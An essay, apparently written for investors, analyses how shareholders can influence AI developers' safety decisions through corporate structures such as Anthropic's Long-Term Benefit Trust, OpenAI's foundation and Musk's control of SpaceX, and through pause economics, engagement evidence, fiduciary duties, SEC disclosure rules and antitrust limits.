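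The trust controls less of the board than the phrase "elects a majority" suggests. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the trust elects three directors outright. It nominates a fourth, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors, but exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, so a founder can help block the trust's fourth choice.

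Vacant board seats can also affect who controls a company. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. He would therefore have decided any vote that split three to three. An investor should check whether the seat is still vacant and whether the tie-break rule still applies after the listing.

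Shareholders have long had some way to overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but for years outsiders couldn't see what it was. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. But loops found no such power in the charter, which let the trust's share be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust consented. The power therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

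Anthropic has now filed that agreement as an exhibit. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anyone relying on the trust should check the clauses on amendment and termination to see whose votes count, how large a majority they need, and whether outside shareholders could block a change.

The charter is a separate document with its own rules for amendment. Under Delaware law, the board proposes a change and shareholders vote on it, and a class of shares gets a separate vote if the change would damage its rights. The founders can therefore defeat any amendment that goes to a general vote, but they shouldn't be able to use an amendment to remove the powers attached to the trust's share without the trust's agreement. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University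 of Texas, who says the structure is still "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character.

It is hard to predict which side employees would take in a dispute over safety. They are more likely than outside shareholders to know whether a model is dangerous. But many own shares whose value depends on growth, and at OpenAI in 2023 an employee revolt helped bring Altman back.

### What it would cost to enforce the trust agreement

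If the trust stopped doing its job, for example by leaving its board seats empty, the trustees, the company and the founders' joint company could each enforce the trust agreement. But they may be the ones at fault.

Outside shareholders can enforce it only if they hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. They can form a group to reach that figure, but they must have held the shares for a year and keep at least 10 per cent until the lawsuit ends. Trustees' own shares and the founders' Class F share don't count towards the total, so essentially only the other Class A shares do.

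At the listing price of $83 a share, the whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That implies about 18 billion shares. Amazon and Google hold 28 per cent of the stock without votes, and Anthropic's charitable fund holds another 6.5 per cent, according to Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*. Taking these away leaves about 11.8 billion voting shares. A tenth of them would cost:

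*1.18 billion shares × $83 = $98 billion*

The true figure may be lower, because the $1.5 trillion may include shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Lichtenberg reports that the charitable fund received 846.8 million shares. If those shares are the 6.5 per cent, the company has only about 13 billion shares and the threshold is about $71 billion. An investor can settle this by looking up the number of Class A shares in the prospectus. For comparison, the public paid a total of $93.5 billion for all the shares in the offering.

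Buyers in the offering cannot bring a case before November 2027. They would also have to keep their shares through litigation that might take years. If the price fell 13 per cent, as it did during Anthropic's first day of trading, a $98 billion holding would lose almost $13 billion. Large index fund managers could meet the conditions most easily because they rarely sell, but several would probably have to act together.

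Suing over the directors' duty to balance profit with the public purpose is far cheaper, since at a listed company Delaware law requires a shareholder to hold only $2 million of stock. But that duty is vague, and outsiders can hardly enforce the more specific promises in the trust agreement.

### Protection from shareholders

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain the purpose of a public benefit charter. He told Ortutay that Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders would have required them to sell, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run Twitter. Anthropic's directors could weigh the public interest before accepting such an offer, and a bidder who bought every Class A share would still not control the general vote.

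The same protection helps a board that wants to delay a model. Most people who buy shares want a return, and some would try to replace directors who kept giving up revenue. Vonk reports that Anthropic's founders, in a letter accompanying the prospectus, reserve the option to slow down for safety, even if that puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. With 50.1 per cent of the general vote, they can do that without losing their seats.

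But the structure shuts out shareholders equally, whether they want more safety or more profit. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and shareholders who objected could not have removed any directors for it. Vonk writes that the company has removed shareholder oversight "on purpose", leaving governments to oversee it.

The founders also have financial interests. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent, but the rest would still be worth $4 billion. They may also care more than an ordinary shareholder about beating rivals. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will slow the pace of frontier AI only if the rest of the industry does too, and expects to lose to rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI.

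So the structure is good for alignment only if the founders are more careful than the shareholders who would otherwise have power. The founders probably are more careful now, but they could keep control for decades, and a buyer has to guess how they will behave when far more money is at stake. A company could reduce this risk without giving profit-seekers more power, for example by letting an AI safety non-profit enforce the trust agreement.

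Refusing to buy any company with unequal votes would be costly. Nearly half of the US technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of share. According to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter, technology companies that have listed with more than one class since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control caused the better returns, but it suggests that investors have little financial reason to boycott founder-controlled companies.

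### OpenAI and SpaceX

Public officials have a larger role in OpenAI's arrangements. Until 2025 a non-profit controlled its business through a complicated structure that limited investors' profits. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, but the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received 26 per cent of the shares.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan. California's attorney general agreed not to oppose it if it met conditions set out in a signed memorandum. According to Stokel-Walker, the foundation keeps the right to appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

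On paper, OpenAI's structure is stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI's foundation can replace the whole board, while Anthropic's trust can freely replace only three of seven directors. OpenAI's safety committee has explicit power to halt a release, which Anthropic's trust lacks. OpenAI's promises are also in an agreement with a state official, who can object without first buying $98 billion of shares.

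But OpenAI's overseers are less independent of the business. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the foundation's wealth depends on the company's value. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a partial exception because he serves only on the foundation's board. So is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, because he attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote there.

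Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the safety committee also chooses to intervene. Altman's quick return after the board dismissed him in 2023 is a reason to be cautious about relying on any legal power to stop him. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, so nobody has yet tested these powers in a dispute about a dangerous model.

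OpenAI may also try to change the terms before it goes public. Fortune quotes one critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure was holding down its share price. When OpenAI publishes a prospectus, investors should compare it with the October 2025 memorandum and ask about every difference.

Control of SpaceX, which owns xAI, is much simpler. Musk holds 84 per cent of the votes, enough to elect directors and approve charter changes, even those that need a two-thirds majority. No trust or foundation limits his control of the board. Other shareholders might sue if he broke the law, but a court is unlikely to treat neglecting alignment as illegal in itself.

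Control by one person can also speed up change. If Musk decided that xAI should use a fifth of its computing power for alignment, nobody at SpaceX could easily stop him. An investor who wants xAI to change would probably do better to persuade Musk, or someone he listens to, than to seek the support of other shareholders. Founders also hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta.

### Authority to pause

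Rohan Sharma, who advises international bodies on AI standards, proposed three tests in October 2026 for whether a developer could keep its promises under commercial pressure. The tests are whether anyone has the authority to pause a release, whether the company has the money to sustain the pause, and what happens to people who ignore it.

To pass the authority test, a company should write down who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release.

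Anthropic meets part of this standard. Its security testers examine each model before release, and a board committee on safety and risk helps oversee the process. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk assessment and release plan are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that rival AI systems already pose similar dangers.

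That right of approval could matter a great deal, since a developer in a race will often be tempted to use this argument. But the right is set out in a policy that Anthropic has rewritten several times in 2026, and the chief executive helps to decide whether the risks are acceptable in the first place. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board. If the trust had no right of approval and thought a release was dangerous, it could advise against it or start replacing directors, but the release might happen before the directors were replaced.

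### Money to sustain a pause

Sharma suggests that, before approving any launch, a board ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The model should cover the computing bills that would continue, the company's promises to customers, and the effect on cash and managers' pay. He treats 90 days as a stress test and doesn't claim it is the right length for every pause.

Investors can roughly estimate the delay's cost themselves. They might assume that Anthropic loses 10 per cent of one quarter's revenue, because existing models keep selling but some customers wait for the new one or go to a rival. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and cash before the listing as $131 billion. The delay would then cost $1.7 billion, about 1.3 per cent of the cash.

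Revenue in the final prospectus is slightly higher, at $17.0 billion, according to Vonk, which still puts the cost of the delay at $1.7 billion. The cash figure needs a bigger correction because the listing added about $117 billion, bringing cash to about $248 billion before any spending since. The delay would use 0.7 per cent of that.

Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. PitchBook's earlier count of $126.8 billion in capital deployed therefore probably measured money raised rather than money spent. Before the listing, Anthropic needed investors less than that count suggested, so they had less leverage over the company.

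The 10 per cent assumption matters more than the exact revenue figure. The table adds two harsher cases. In the last case, the delay keeps revenue flat in the next quarter, when it would otherwise have grown by another 45 per cent, as it did in the third quarter.

| Effect of a 90-day delay | Lost revenue | Share of $131 billion | Share of $248 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of revenue lost for one quarter | $1.7 billion | 1.3 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
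| 10 per cent of revenue lost for a year | $6.8 billion | 5.2 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| One quarter's growth lost | $7.7 billion | 5.8 per cent | 3.1 per cent |

Anthropic could afford any of these. The actual loss of cash would be smaller, because serving fewer customers costs less.

Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion under its computing contracts in the year from 30 September 2026, or roughly $17 billion in an average 90 days. It owes this money whether or not it pauses, so the contracts don't make the pause more expensive, but they do reduce the cash available to absorb the loss. If Anthropic paid the whole year's bill from its $248 billion, it would have $177 billion left, and a $1.7 billion loss would still be only 1 per cent of that. It could also use chips reserved for the delayed model to test that model more thoroughly.

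A pause that stopped growth for years would force Anthropic to renegotiate contracts, borrow or sell more shares, because it has ordered computing power on the assumption that it will keep growing. Zinner puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Revenue of $17.0 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, would not cover the payments due in the first year, even before wages and other costs. Meeting the full commitments would take more than 13 years of that revenue.

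Anthropic's partners might also withhold money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make its funding conditional on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Google had $10 billion left to provide after the listing, so a delay that made Anthropic miss a target might hold up some of that money. An investor who wants a developer to be able to pause should ask how many of its contracts impose harsher terms when revenue falls.

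A falling share price could create more pressure than the lost revenue. A 1 per cent fall at a company worth $1.5 trillion costs its shareholders $15 billion, almost nine times the $1.7 billion in the first case. The fall wouldn't affect the company's cash, but many of the people deciding on the pause, and most of those carrying it out, own shares.

### Consequences for bypassing a pause

For the third test, Sharma wants the developer to report any unauthorised release promptly to the responsible board committee, then plan how to correct the failure and set clear penalties for those who ordered the release. Without penalties, a manager whose bonus depends on a launch may decide that apologising afterwards is easier than getting approval first.

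The hardest case is removing a chief executive who ignores a pause. At Anthropic, this would normally take four votes on a full board of seven. The trust's three secure directors would need one more vote, most likely from the director whom the trust can appoint only with the nominating committee's consent. At OpenAI, the foundation could replace directors until a majority supported dismissal, though it would have to withstand the kind of revolt that brought Altman back. At SpaceX, Musk would in effect have to agree to his own removal.

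Since dismissing a chief executive is so difficult, investors should look for smaller penalties that take effect automatically. A company could write into his contract that he loses a year's bonus if he releases a model without a required approval, and that the company must publish the breach within 30 days. Shareholders could check such a rule by reading the contract, and it would apply even if directors were unwilling to confront him.

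## Keeping the shares and engaging the company

A shareholder who finds that a developer has no penalty for releasing a model without approval can sell the shares, or keep them and ask the company to adopt a penalty. *Engagement* means using an owner's access to ask a company to change, first in letters and meetings and then by voting. Selling barely moves the share price unless a large part of the market also sells, so engagement looks like the better choice. But it works only if somebody at the company listens, and founders can outvote all other shareholders at most of the listed developers.

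### Why small shareholders vote well and sell badly

Economists call the two choices exit and voice. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares them in a mathematical model of pollution. Each company either does harm worth *h* to the public or pays *d* to avoid it, and society gains from avoiding it if *h* is larger than *d*. Some investors are slightly altruistic and value each dollar that other people gain or lose at λ dollars of their own, where λ is between 0 and 1. An investor with a λ of 0.01 would give up $1 if it brought other people more than $100.

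To apply the model with invented figures, suppose an AI developer could properly monitor the AI agents it uses internally. This would cost its shareholders $200 million and reduce the expected harm to the public by $1 billion, so society would gain $800 million.

An investor with a λ of 0.01 will not sell to bring this about. In the model, shares in careless and careful companies cost the same, but the careless companies earn more because the careful ones have paid for the clean-up. Switching to careful companies therefore means accepting a lower return. Selfish investors also buy some of the shares that altruists sell, which weakens the effect on the companies. As a result, an altruist who sells bears most of the cost of whatever clean-up the sale causes. Broccardo and colleagues show that nobody sells if even the most altruistic investor values the harm avoided at less than three-quarters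 of the clean-up cost. Here the investor values it at $10 million (0.01 × $1 billion), well below the threshold of $150 million. Selling would start to make sense only at a λ of 0.15 or more.

The same investor would happily vote for the monitoring. If they own one hundred-millionth of the company, they lose $2 when the vote passes. Everyone else gains about $800 million, which the investor values at $8 million. Voting works better than selling because all the shareholders pay, including those who voted against, much as everyone pays a tax. In general, a shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company votes yes if:

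*λ × (h − (1 − s) × d) > s × d*

The left side is the net gain to other people, weighted by λ, and the right side is the shareholder's own loss.

| Shareholder | Stake | Own loss | Net gain to others | Smallest λ that produces a yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small investor | One hundred-millionth | $2 | $800 million | Almost anything above zero |
| One Anthropic founder | 1.3 per cent | $2.7 million | $803 million | 0.003 |
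| Founder with a fifth of the company | 20 per cent | $40 million | $840 million | 0.048 |
| Sole owner | 100 per cent | $200 million | $1 billion | 0.2 |

Now suppose the founder with a fifth of the company holds shares with ten votes each, and so casts 71 per cent of the votes. If the founder's λ is also 0.01, they value the public's gain at $8.4 million but would personally lose $40 million. They vote no, and the proposal fails even if every other shareholder supports it. Broccardo and colleagues named Mark Zuckerberg's majority at Facebook, now Meta, as a case where engagement is infeasible. They also expect founders who anticipate successful engagement to adopt unequal voting shares to prevent it.

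The table suggests that a founder's share of the profits matters as well as their votes. Anthropic's founders jointly control the general vote, but each owns only about 1.3 per cent of the company. A founder who gives away 80 per cent of that, as all seven have pledged, would vote for the monitoring with a λ below 0.001. On money alone, Anthropic's founders should be easier to persuade than a founder who owns a fifth of a company. The calculation leaves out other motives, such as the wish to beat rivals.

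Broccardo and colleagues give the example of the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million on incinerating a toxic chemical but instead released it into the Ohio River, where it did an estimated $350 million of damage. Incineration would have cost the Bronfman family, which owned about 20 per cent of DuPont, $3.8 million. It would have cost an investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 (in today's market) 19 cents. There is no evidence that the family took part in the decision, but the example shows why a small shareholder can be a better judge of such questions than a large one.

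### What the model assumes

Voting produces the best outcome in the model only if most investors are at least slightly altruistic. If most are purely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling works better, though still not well. The model also assumes that the vote is binding, unlike most US shareholder proposals.

Everyone in the model knows how large *h* and *d* are. In AI, people who equally want to prevent a catastrophe disagree about whether more monitoring would help much, and the company knows more about its AI models than its shareholders do. Its managers may have good reasons for refusing a request, or they may use their better information to avoid an expensive change. An investor can therefore ask for information before asking for action.

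Broccardo and colleagues also leave out how one company affects another. If a careful developer loses customers to a careless one, some of the harm moves to the careless developer. Suppose 85 per cent of the $1 billion in avoided harm reappeared at rivals. The monitoring would then prevent only $150 million of harm at a cost of $200 million, and altruistic shareholders should vote against it. This objection is much stronger against a long delay than against monitoring or outside reviews, which rarely drive customers away.

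Most people hold shares through funds, so their altruism affects the company only if the fund acts on it. Fund managers can ask clients how to vote, let them vote themselves, as BlackRock has begun to do for some, or advertise a voting policy and attract investors who agree with it. Someone must also pay to put a proposal to a vote. A fund could charge its investors for this, but Broccardo and colleagues calculate that in a case like DuPont's, if each proposal cost $1 million, only people with a λ above about 0.003 would join the fund.

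Selling can attract more publicity than voting, an advantage that the main model omits. A shareholder vote makes the news perhaps twice, at the announcement and the count, while a divestment campaign can do so each time a famous investor joins. Broccardo and colleagues accept that a determined minority might therefore achieve more by selling publicly. For AI, this argument is strongest for a well-known investor who sells to persuade voters or governments.

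### Evidence from other industries

*Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) summarises the best-known study of engagement, which Karakaş conducted with Elroy Dimson and Xi Li. The study followed one large institutional investor that pressed 613 listed US companies for changes between 1999 and 2009. It covered 2,152 sequences of engagement, each made up of repeated contacts with a company about an issue, and counted a sequence as successful when the company made the change the investor wanted. This happened in 18 per cent of cases. The success rate was 24 per cent for requests about corporate governance but 13 per cent for environmental and social requests, which probably resemble alignment more closely. Success took nearly a year and a half on average, though half of the successes came within about a year.

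If each alignment request also had a 13 per cent chance, an investor would need to make five unrelated requests for an even chance of at least one success. In practice the chances are linked, because a founder who refuses one request is likely to refuse the rest. Success was more common at companies that worried about their reputation, could afford the change and had granted an earlier request. It was also more common when other investors joined in, especially on environmental and social issues. The investor mostly targeted large, mature companies that were performing poorly, whereas AI developers have been growing fast and may see less reason to listen.

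Engagement did not seem to cost shareholders anything. In the year after the first contact, the companies' shares beat those of similar-sized companies by 2.3 per cent on average, and by 7.1 per cent where the engagement succeeded. The market did not react to failed engagements. A trustee can use these figures to answer the claim that engagement lowers returns, but they do not prove that engagement raised them. A company whose business is recovering may find it easier to grant requests, and its shares would have risen anyway. Some of the companies might also have made the changes without being asked.

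Results look much worse for responsible funds as a group. In *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (2023), Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues examined data on pollution, board diversity, employee satisfaction and workplace safety. Responsible funds chose companies that performed better on these measures. To test whether the funds also changed companies, the researchers used an event that shifted money into responsible funds for reasons unrelated to how the companies behaved, and found no significant improvement. They also found that 81 per cent of responsible funds claimed to engage with companies, but saw little sign that the funds used shareholder proposals to do so. The researchers call this "impact washing".

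The two studies are compatible. Dimson, Karakaş and Li studied an investor that made thousands of specific requests, while Heath and colleagues measured the effect of responsible funds owning more of a company, whether or not they asked it for anything. So investors can tell little about a fund's influence from its "responsible" label. An investor choosing a fund to press AI developers should ask for a dated list of its requests and the companies' answers.

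Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign fund, reports a more recent test in *Responsible investment 2025*. The fund examined 59 companies that it had asked to adopt a target for net zero greenhouse gas emissions. Ten of them (17 per cent) set a science-based target between 2021 and 2025. The fund compared the 59 companies with others it had not engaged, some matched by industry, size and emissions, and some whose emissions fell just below its threshold for engagement.

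The comparison groups make this a better test of cause than a simple success rate, but the result depends heavily on which group is used. The share of companies that set targets ranged from 2 to 16 per cent across the groups. Engagement might explain nine of the ten targets if the lowest figure is the baseline, but fewer than one if the highest is. The fund was also assessing its own work, and companies that set targets may not meet them. Broccardo and colleagues cite stronger evidence on conduct from a 2021 study by Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, who used data on individual plants. Companies that received environmental shareholder proposals from activist investors went on to release less toxic pollution and greenhouse gas.

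This evidence makes engagement worth trying where companies have something to lose by refusing. However, none of it comes from companies that train powerful AI models, and little of it involves requests as expensive as delaying a major product.

### Running an engagement

An engagement should begin with a request that the company can grant and an outsider can check. "Take alignment more seriously" meets neither condition. A SpaceX shareholder could ask the company to write and publish a procedure linking xAI's risk thresholds to release decisions, which reviewers found missing. An Alphabet shareholder could ask which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. Either company could answer within weeks and with little effort, and the answer would make it easier to ask for something more demanding next.

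Investors can make specific requests of the companies whose shares they hold. In 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management opened talks with the mining companies Rio Tinto and South32, which are partners in a bauxite mine in the Brazilian Amazon. It wanted the mine to adopt a leading environmental and social standard, aim for no net loss of nature, and disclose more about its performance. The fund's staff also visited the mine to compare the companies' answers with what they saw.

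The request must then reach someone with the power to grant it. Companies usually direct shareholders to an investor relations team, which can introduce them to specialists or prevent them from meeting any. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), a report by a non-profit that ranks companies on their social impact, describes both outcomes. Microsoft, for example, gave a group of investors access to its chief responsible AI officer. A shareholder should ask for a meeting with the chair of whichever board committee oversees AI risk, and name the document that gives the committee that job. At Anthropic, a request to put an AI safety expert in the Long-Term Benefit Trust's empty seat should go to the trustees, who will fill it.

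A deadline stops a company from prolonging talks for years without acting. In 2013, Norway's finance ministry asked Norges Bank to engage with Shell over oil spills in the Niger Delta for five to ten years, and the bank later added two more. The engagement ended in 2025 after Shell sold its onshore business in Nigeria. The sale removed the problem from Shell's accounts but did not by itself clean up the spills. The bank allowed only up to two years for talks with the French group Bolloré about human rights, and excluded its shares in 2025 after attempts at engagement.

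Two years is too long to wait on most requests about AI. Anthropic revises its safety policy so often that a request about one version could be out of date before the next meeting. A shareholder might ask for a written answer within 30 days and a decision before the next major model release. Building a monitoring system could reasonably take longer, but the company can agree on dates for each stage.

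If the deadline passes, the investor can make the request harder to ignore:

1. Publish a letter with the request, the date it was first made and the company's reply. This costs little and lets other shareholders join.
2. Vote against the director responsible, and explain why before the meeting. Norges Bank Investment Management publishes its votes five days in advance. In 2025 it voted against at least one director at 35 companies because of environmental or social risks, although it backed the board on 94 per cent of all resolutions.
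3. File a shareholder proposal, if the investor meets the conditions for doing so.
4. Sell, and state publicly what the company would have to do for the investor to return.

The order of escalation can change. An investor who discovers that a developer has misled its outside reviewers might go straight to a public letter. Selling normally comes last because it gives up the vote and the access that came with the shares. It can still be part of the negotiation if the investor really will buy back in. Norway's fund, for example, reversed 14 of its earlier risk-based divestments in 2025.

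Founder control weakens a vote against a director but does not make it useless. Musk holds 84 per cent of the votes at SpaceX, so if half of the other votes were cast against a director, the director would still win 92 per cent, which the company could call an overwhelming endorsement. Investors should therefore publish the result without the founder's votes, which here would be an even split. A founder can ignore that too, but employees, customers and regulators would know that independent shareholders were unhappy.

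### What investors have asked AI companies to do

Norges Bank Investment Management has published some of the most detailed expectations for AI of any large investor. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, the fund's chief executive and its head of governance, expect boards to be accountable for how companies develop and use AI. They want companies to have their AI systems independently checked and regularly audited, and to apply extra controls to systems that could do severe harm. They also favour regulation and note that many experts have suggested an international oversight body.

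The expectations come close to addressing alignment in one line, which says companies should be able to explain how their AI systems were designed, trained and tested, and how they "align with human values and intent". The expectations also call for "effective human oversight and control". A safety-minded shareholder could quote both passages to a developer as the stated view of one of the world's largest investors. But the expectations apply to every company that develops or uses AI, including banks and retailers, and contain no test of whether a developer has met them.

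Norway's wealth fund issued its first guidance on AI in August 2023. A year later, Carine Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that companies generally needed to do more and boards in particular had to learn about the technology, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). The fund was then worth $1.7 trillion and owned about 1.5 per cent of all listed shares.

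It is hard to tell how often the fund has raised alignment since. In 2025 it held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies, and discussed governance or sustainability at 1,498 of those meetings. Norges Bank Investment Management breaks these down into 21 topics. Climate change came up at 422 meetings and data privacy at 16, but AI has no category. Some of the hundreds of meetings in the "other" categories may have covered AI. If the fund counted meetings about AI separately, outsiders could at least see whether its expectations had led to any requests.

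The largest joint effort is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which the World Benchmarking Alliance convened in 2022. It began with 32 investors managing $6.9 trillion, and by November 2025 it had 64 managing $11.3 trillion, including Amundi, Fidelity International and HSBC Asset Management. Small groups of members approach each company, supported by the alliance's research and by 14 civil society organisations.

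The coalition originally asked 44 technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI, and 19 did so for the first time within about a year and a half. That is 43 per cent, far above the 13 per cent that Dimson, Karakaş and Li found for environmental and social requests. But publishing principles is about the least demanding thing an investor could ask for, and the World Benchmarking Alliance itself calls it a "safe" disclosure.

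Many companies were also publishing principles for other reasons. ChatGPT appeared two months after the coalition started, and governments were preparing laws. Of the 200 companies the alliance tracks, 44 had principles in early 2023 and 71 in September 2024, so at least eight of the 27 newcomers were not among the coalition's 19. Some companies told the coalition privately that its pressure had prompted or hastened their decision, so it deserves part of the credit, but nobody has published a comparison with similar companies that would show how much.

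In its current phase, the coalition asks how companies put their principles into practice. By November 2025, 52 of the 76 companies it had approached had responded in some way, and 31 had agreed to a meeting. The companies that matter most for alignment were among the least willing to talk, though Microsoft engaged seriously. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave little more than an acknowledgement, or nothing, and Nvidia, which supplies most developers' chips, stopped engaging. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not on the list, which covers large and mostly publicly traded companies.

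Large companies seem more willing to answer researchers than investors. Those that responded only to the alliance's benchmarking team averaged about twice the revenue of those that responded only to investors, though a few very large companies account for most of the gap. An investor whom Alphabet ignores might therefore learn more by asking a rating organisation to add a question to its survey.

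Very little of the coalition's work has concerned alignment. It asks companies about human rights, board oversight, impact assessments and risk management, but not about alignment or the loss of human control. Its closest request is for evidence of effective red teaming (adversarial testing). Such tests can reveal deception, but a company could satisfy the request by checking whether its chatbot insults people. The coalition also wants AI committees to be able to veto products, which would help alignment if the members understood the danger.

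Progress on the harder requests has been slow. The World Benchmarking Alliance later found that none of the 200 companies showed evidence of comprehensive human rights assessments covering their AI systems. This suggests that if the coalition took up alignment, companies would probably publish a statement fairly soon but resist giving outsiders the evidence to check it.

There is less evidence on private companies. Reframe Venture, a network that promotes responsible investing among venture funds, surveyed 56 venture investors, which is too few to represent the industry. Funds that answer such a survey also probably care more about responsibility than those that do not. Most venture funds back companies that build products on other companies' models. These funds can ask a start-up how it tests its chatbot, but they have no right to ask the developer that trained the underlying model.

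### Duties to beneficiaries

People who manage other people's money are limited in the causes they can spend it on. US law on private pensions requires trustees to act solely in the interest of members and for the purpose of providing their benefits. Trustees can press a developer on alignment if they expect doing so to protect the fund's value. Their legal position would be much weaker if they gave up returns to make the world safer.

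The financial argument is strongest for a fund that holds shares across the whole market. Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion, of which $2 billion is in one developer. If more testing lowered that developer's value by 1 per cent, the fund would lose $20 million. If a serious AI accident took 10 per cent off its other $98 billion, it would lose $9.8 billion. The testing would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the accident by just over 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, so the trustees should record how they reached their estimate and what would change their minds.

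A Texas case shows the risk. In January 2025 a federal judge ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to its employees' pension plan by letting the ESG aims of its fund manager, BlackRock, influence how the plan was run. The judge later awarded no damages because the employees had not proved a loss. Trustees in Britain have slightly more freedom. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2014 that trustees may act on non-financial concerns if they have good reason to think members share those concerns and if doing so does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. People who invest their own money, such as Jaan Tallinn, can give up as much return as they wish.

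Several US states have added their own restrictions. Florida passed a law in 2023 that requires managers of state money to base decisions on financial factors alone. Texas restricts state business with financial companies that it believes boycott the oil and gas industry, and in 2024 its school fund withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock. Although these measures were written with climate and social campaigns in mind, a manager with clients in such states may avoid any public campaign that opponents could label ESG, including one about alignment. Describing alignment as a portfolio risk helps if the manager can show the analysis behind it.

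The fund's owner can also impose political limits. In November 2025 Norway's government stopped Norges Bank from making new ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. The bank could still sell shares for financial reasons, but a company that ignored its ethical concerns had less reason to fear exclusion.

### Pressure and disclosure rules

In February 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made it riskier for the largest fund managers to press companies. Anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares must report the stake. Passive investors can file the short Schedule 13G, but those trying to influence control of the company must file the longer Schedule 13D, disclose their plans and update the filing quickly. Having to use the longer form would be very expensive for an index fund manager with large stakes in thousands of companies.

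Under the new guidance, a manager can still tell a board that it favours outside testing of AI models and explain how that view affects its votes. But it may lose the right to file the short form if it says it will vote against the chair unless the company agrees to the testing. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies while they studied the change. The guidance therefore discourages the investors with the most votes from attaching a consequence to a deadline, which is the most useful step in an engagement.

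Smaller investors can make that threat freely. A 5 per cent holding of Anthropic's Class A shares would cost about $49 billion, half the estimated cost of enforcing the trust agreement. But if investors agree to vote together, the SEC may treat them as a group and add up their holdings. Coalition members can reduce this risk by sharing research and making similar requests but deciding separately how to vote.

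### Asking several developers to slow down

A safety-minded investor may want all the leading developers to slow down together, since one that slows down alone loses customers to the rest. Asking for this carries a high legal risk, because US competition law forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a good motive is not usually a defence. In 1978 a professional society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable.

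Investors who own shares in several rivals can be accused of organising such an agreement. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming they had used their stakes in competing coal companies, and their membership of climate groups, to reduce coal production. The managers denied it. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The ruling did not establish that the claims are true, but it means fund managers have to take them seriously.

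A request about AI could look similar. Suppose an investor asks OpenAI to delay its next model by three months, then tells Anthropic that OpenAI will do so if Anthropic does. The investor may have helped two competitors reach an agreement, even if they never spoke to each other. It would be much safer to ask each company separately to adopt a rule that makes sense whatever its rivals do, such as not releasing a model until outside reviewers have reported. The investor should keep each company's answer from the others and take legal advice before joining a campaign that calls for a delay of a specific length.

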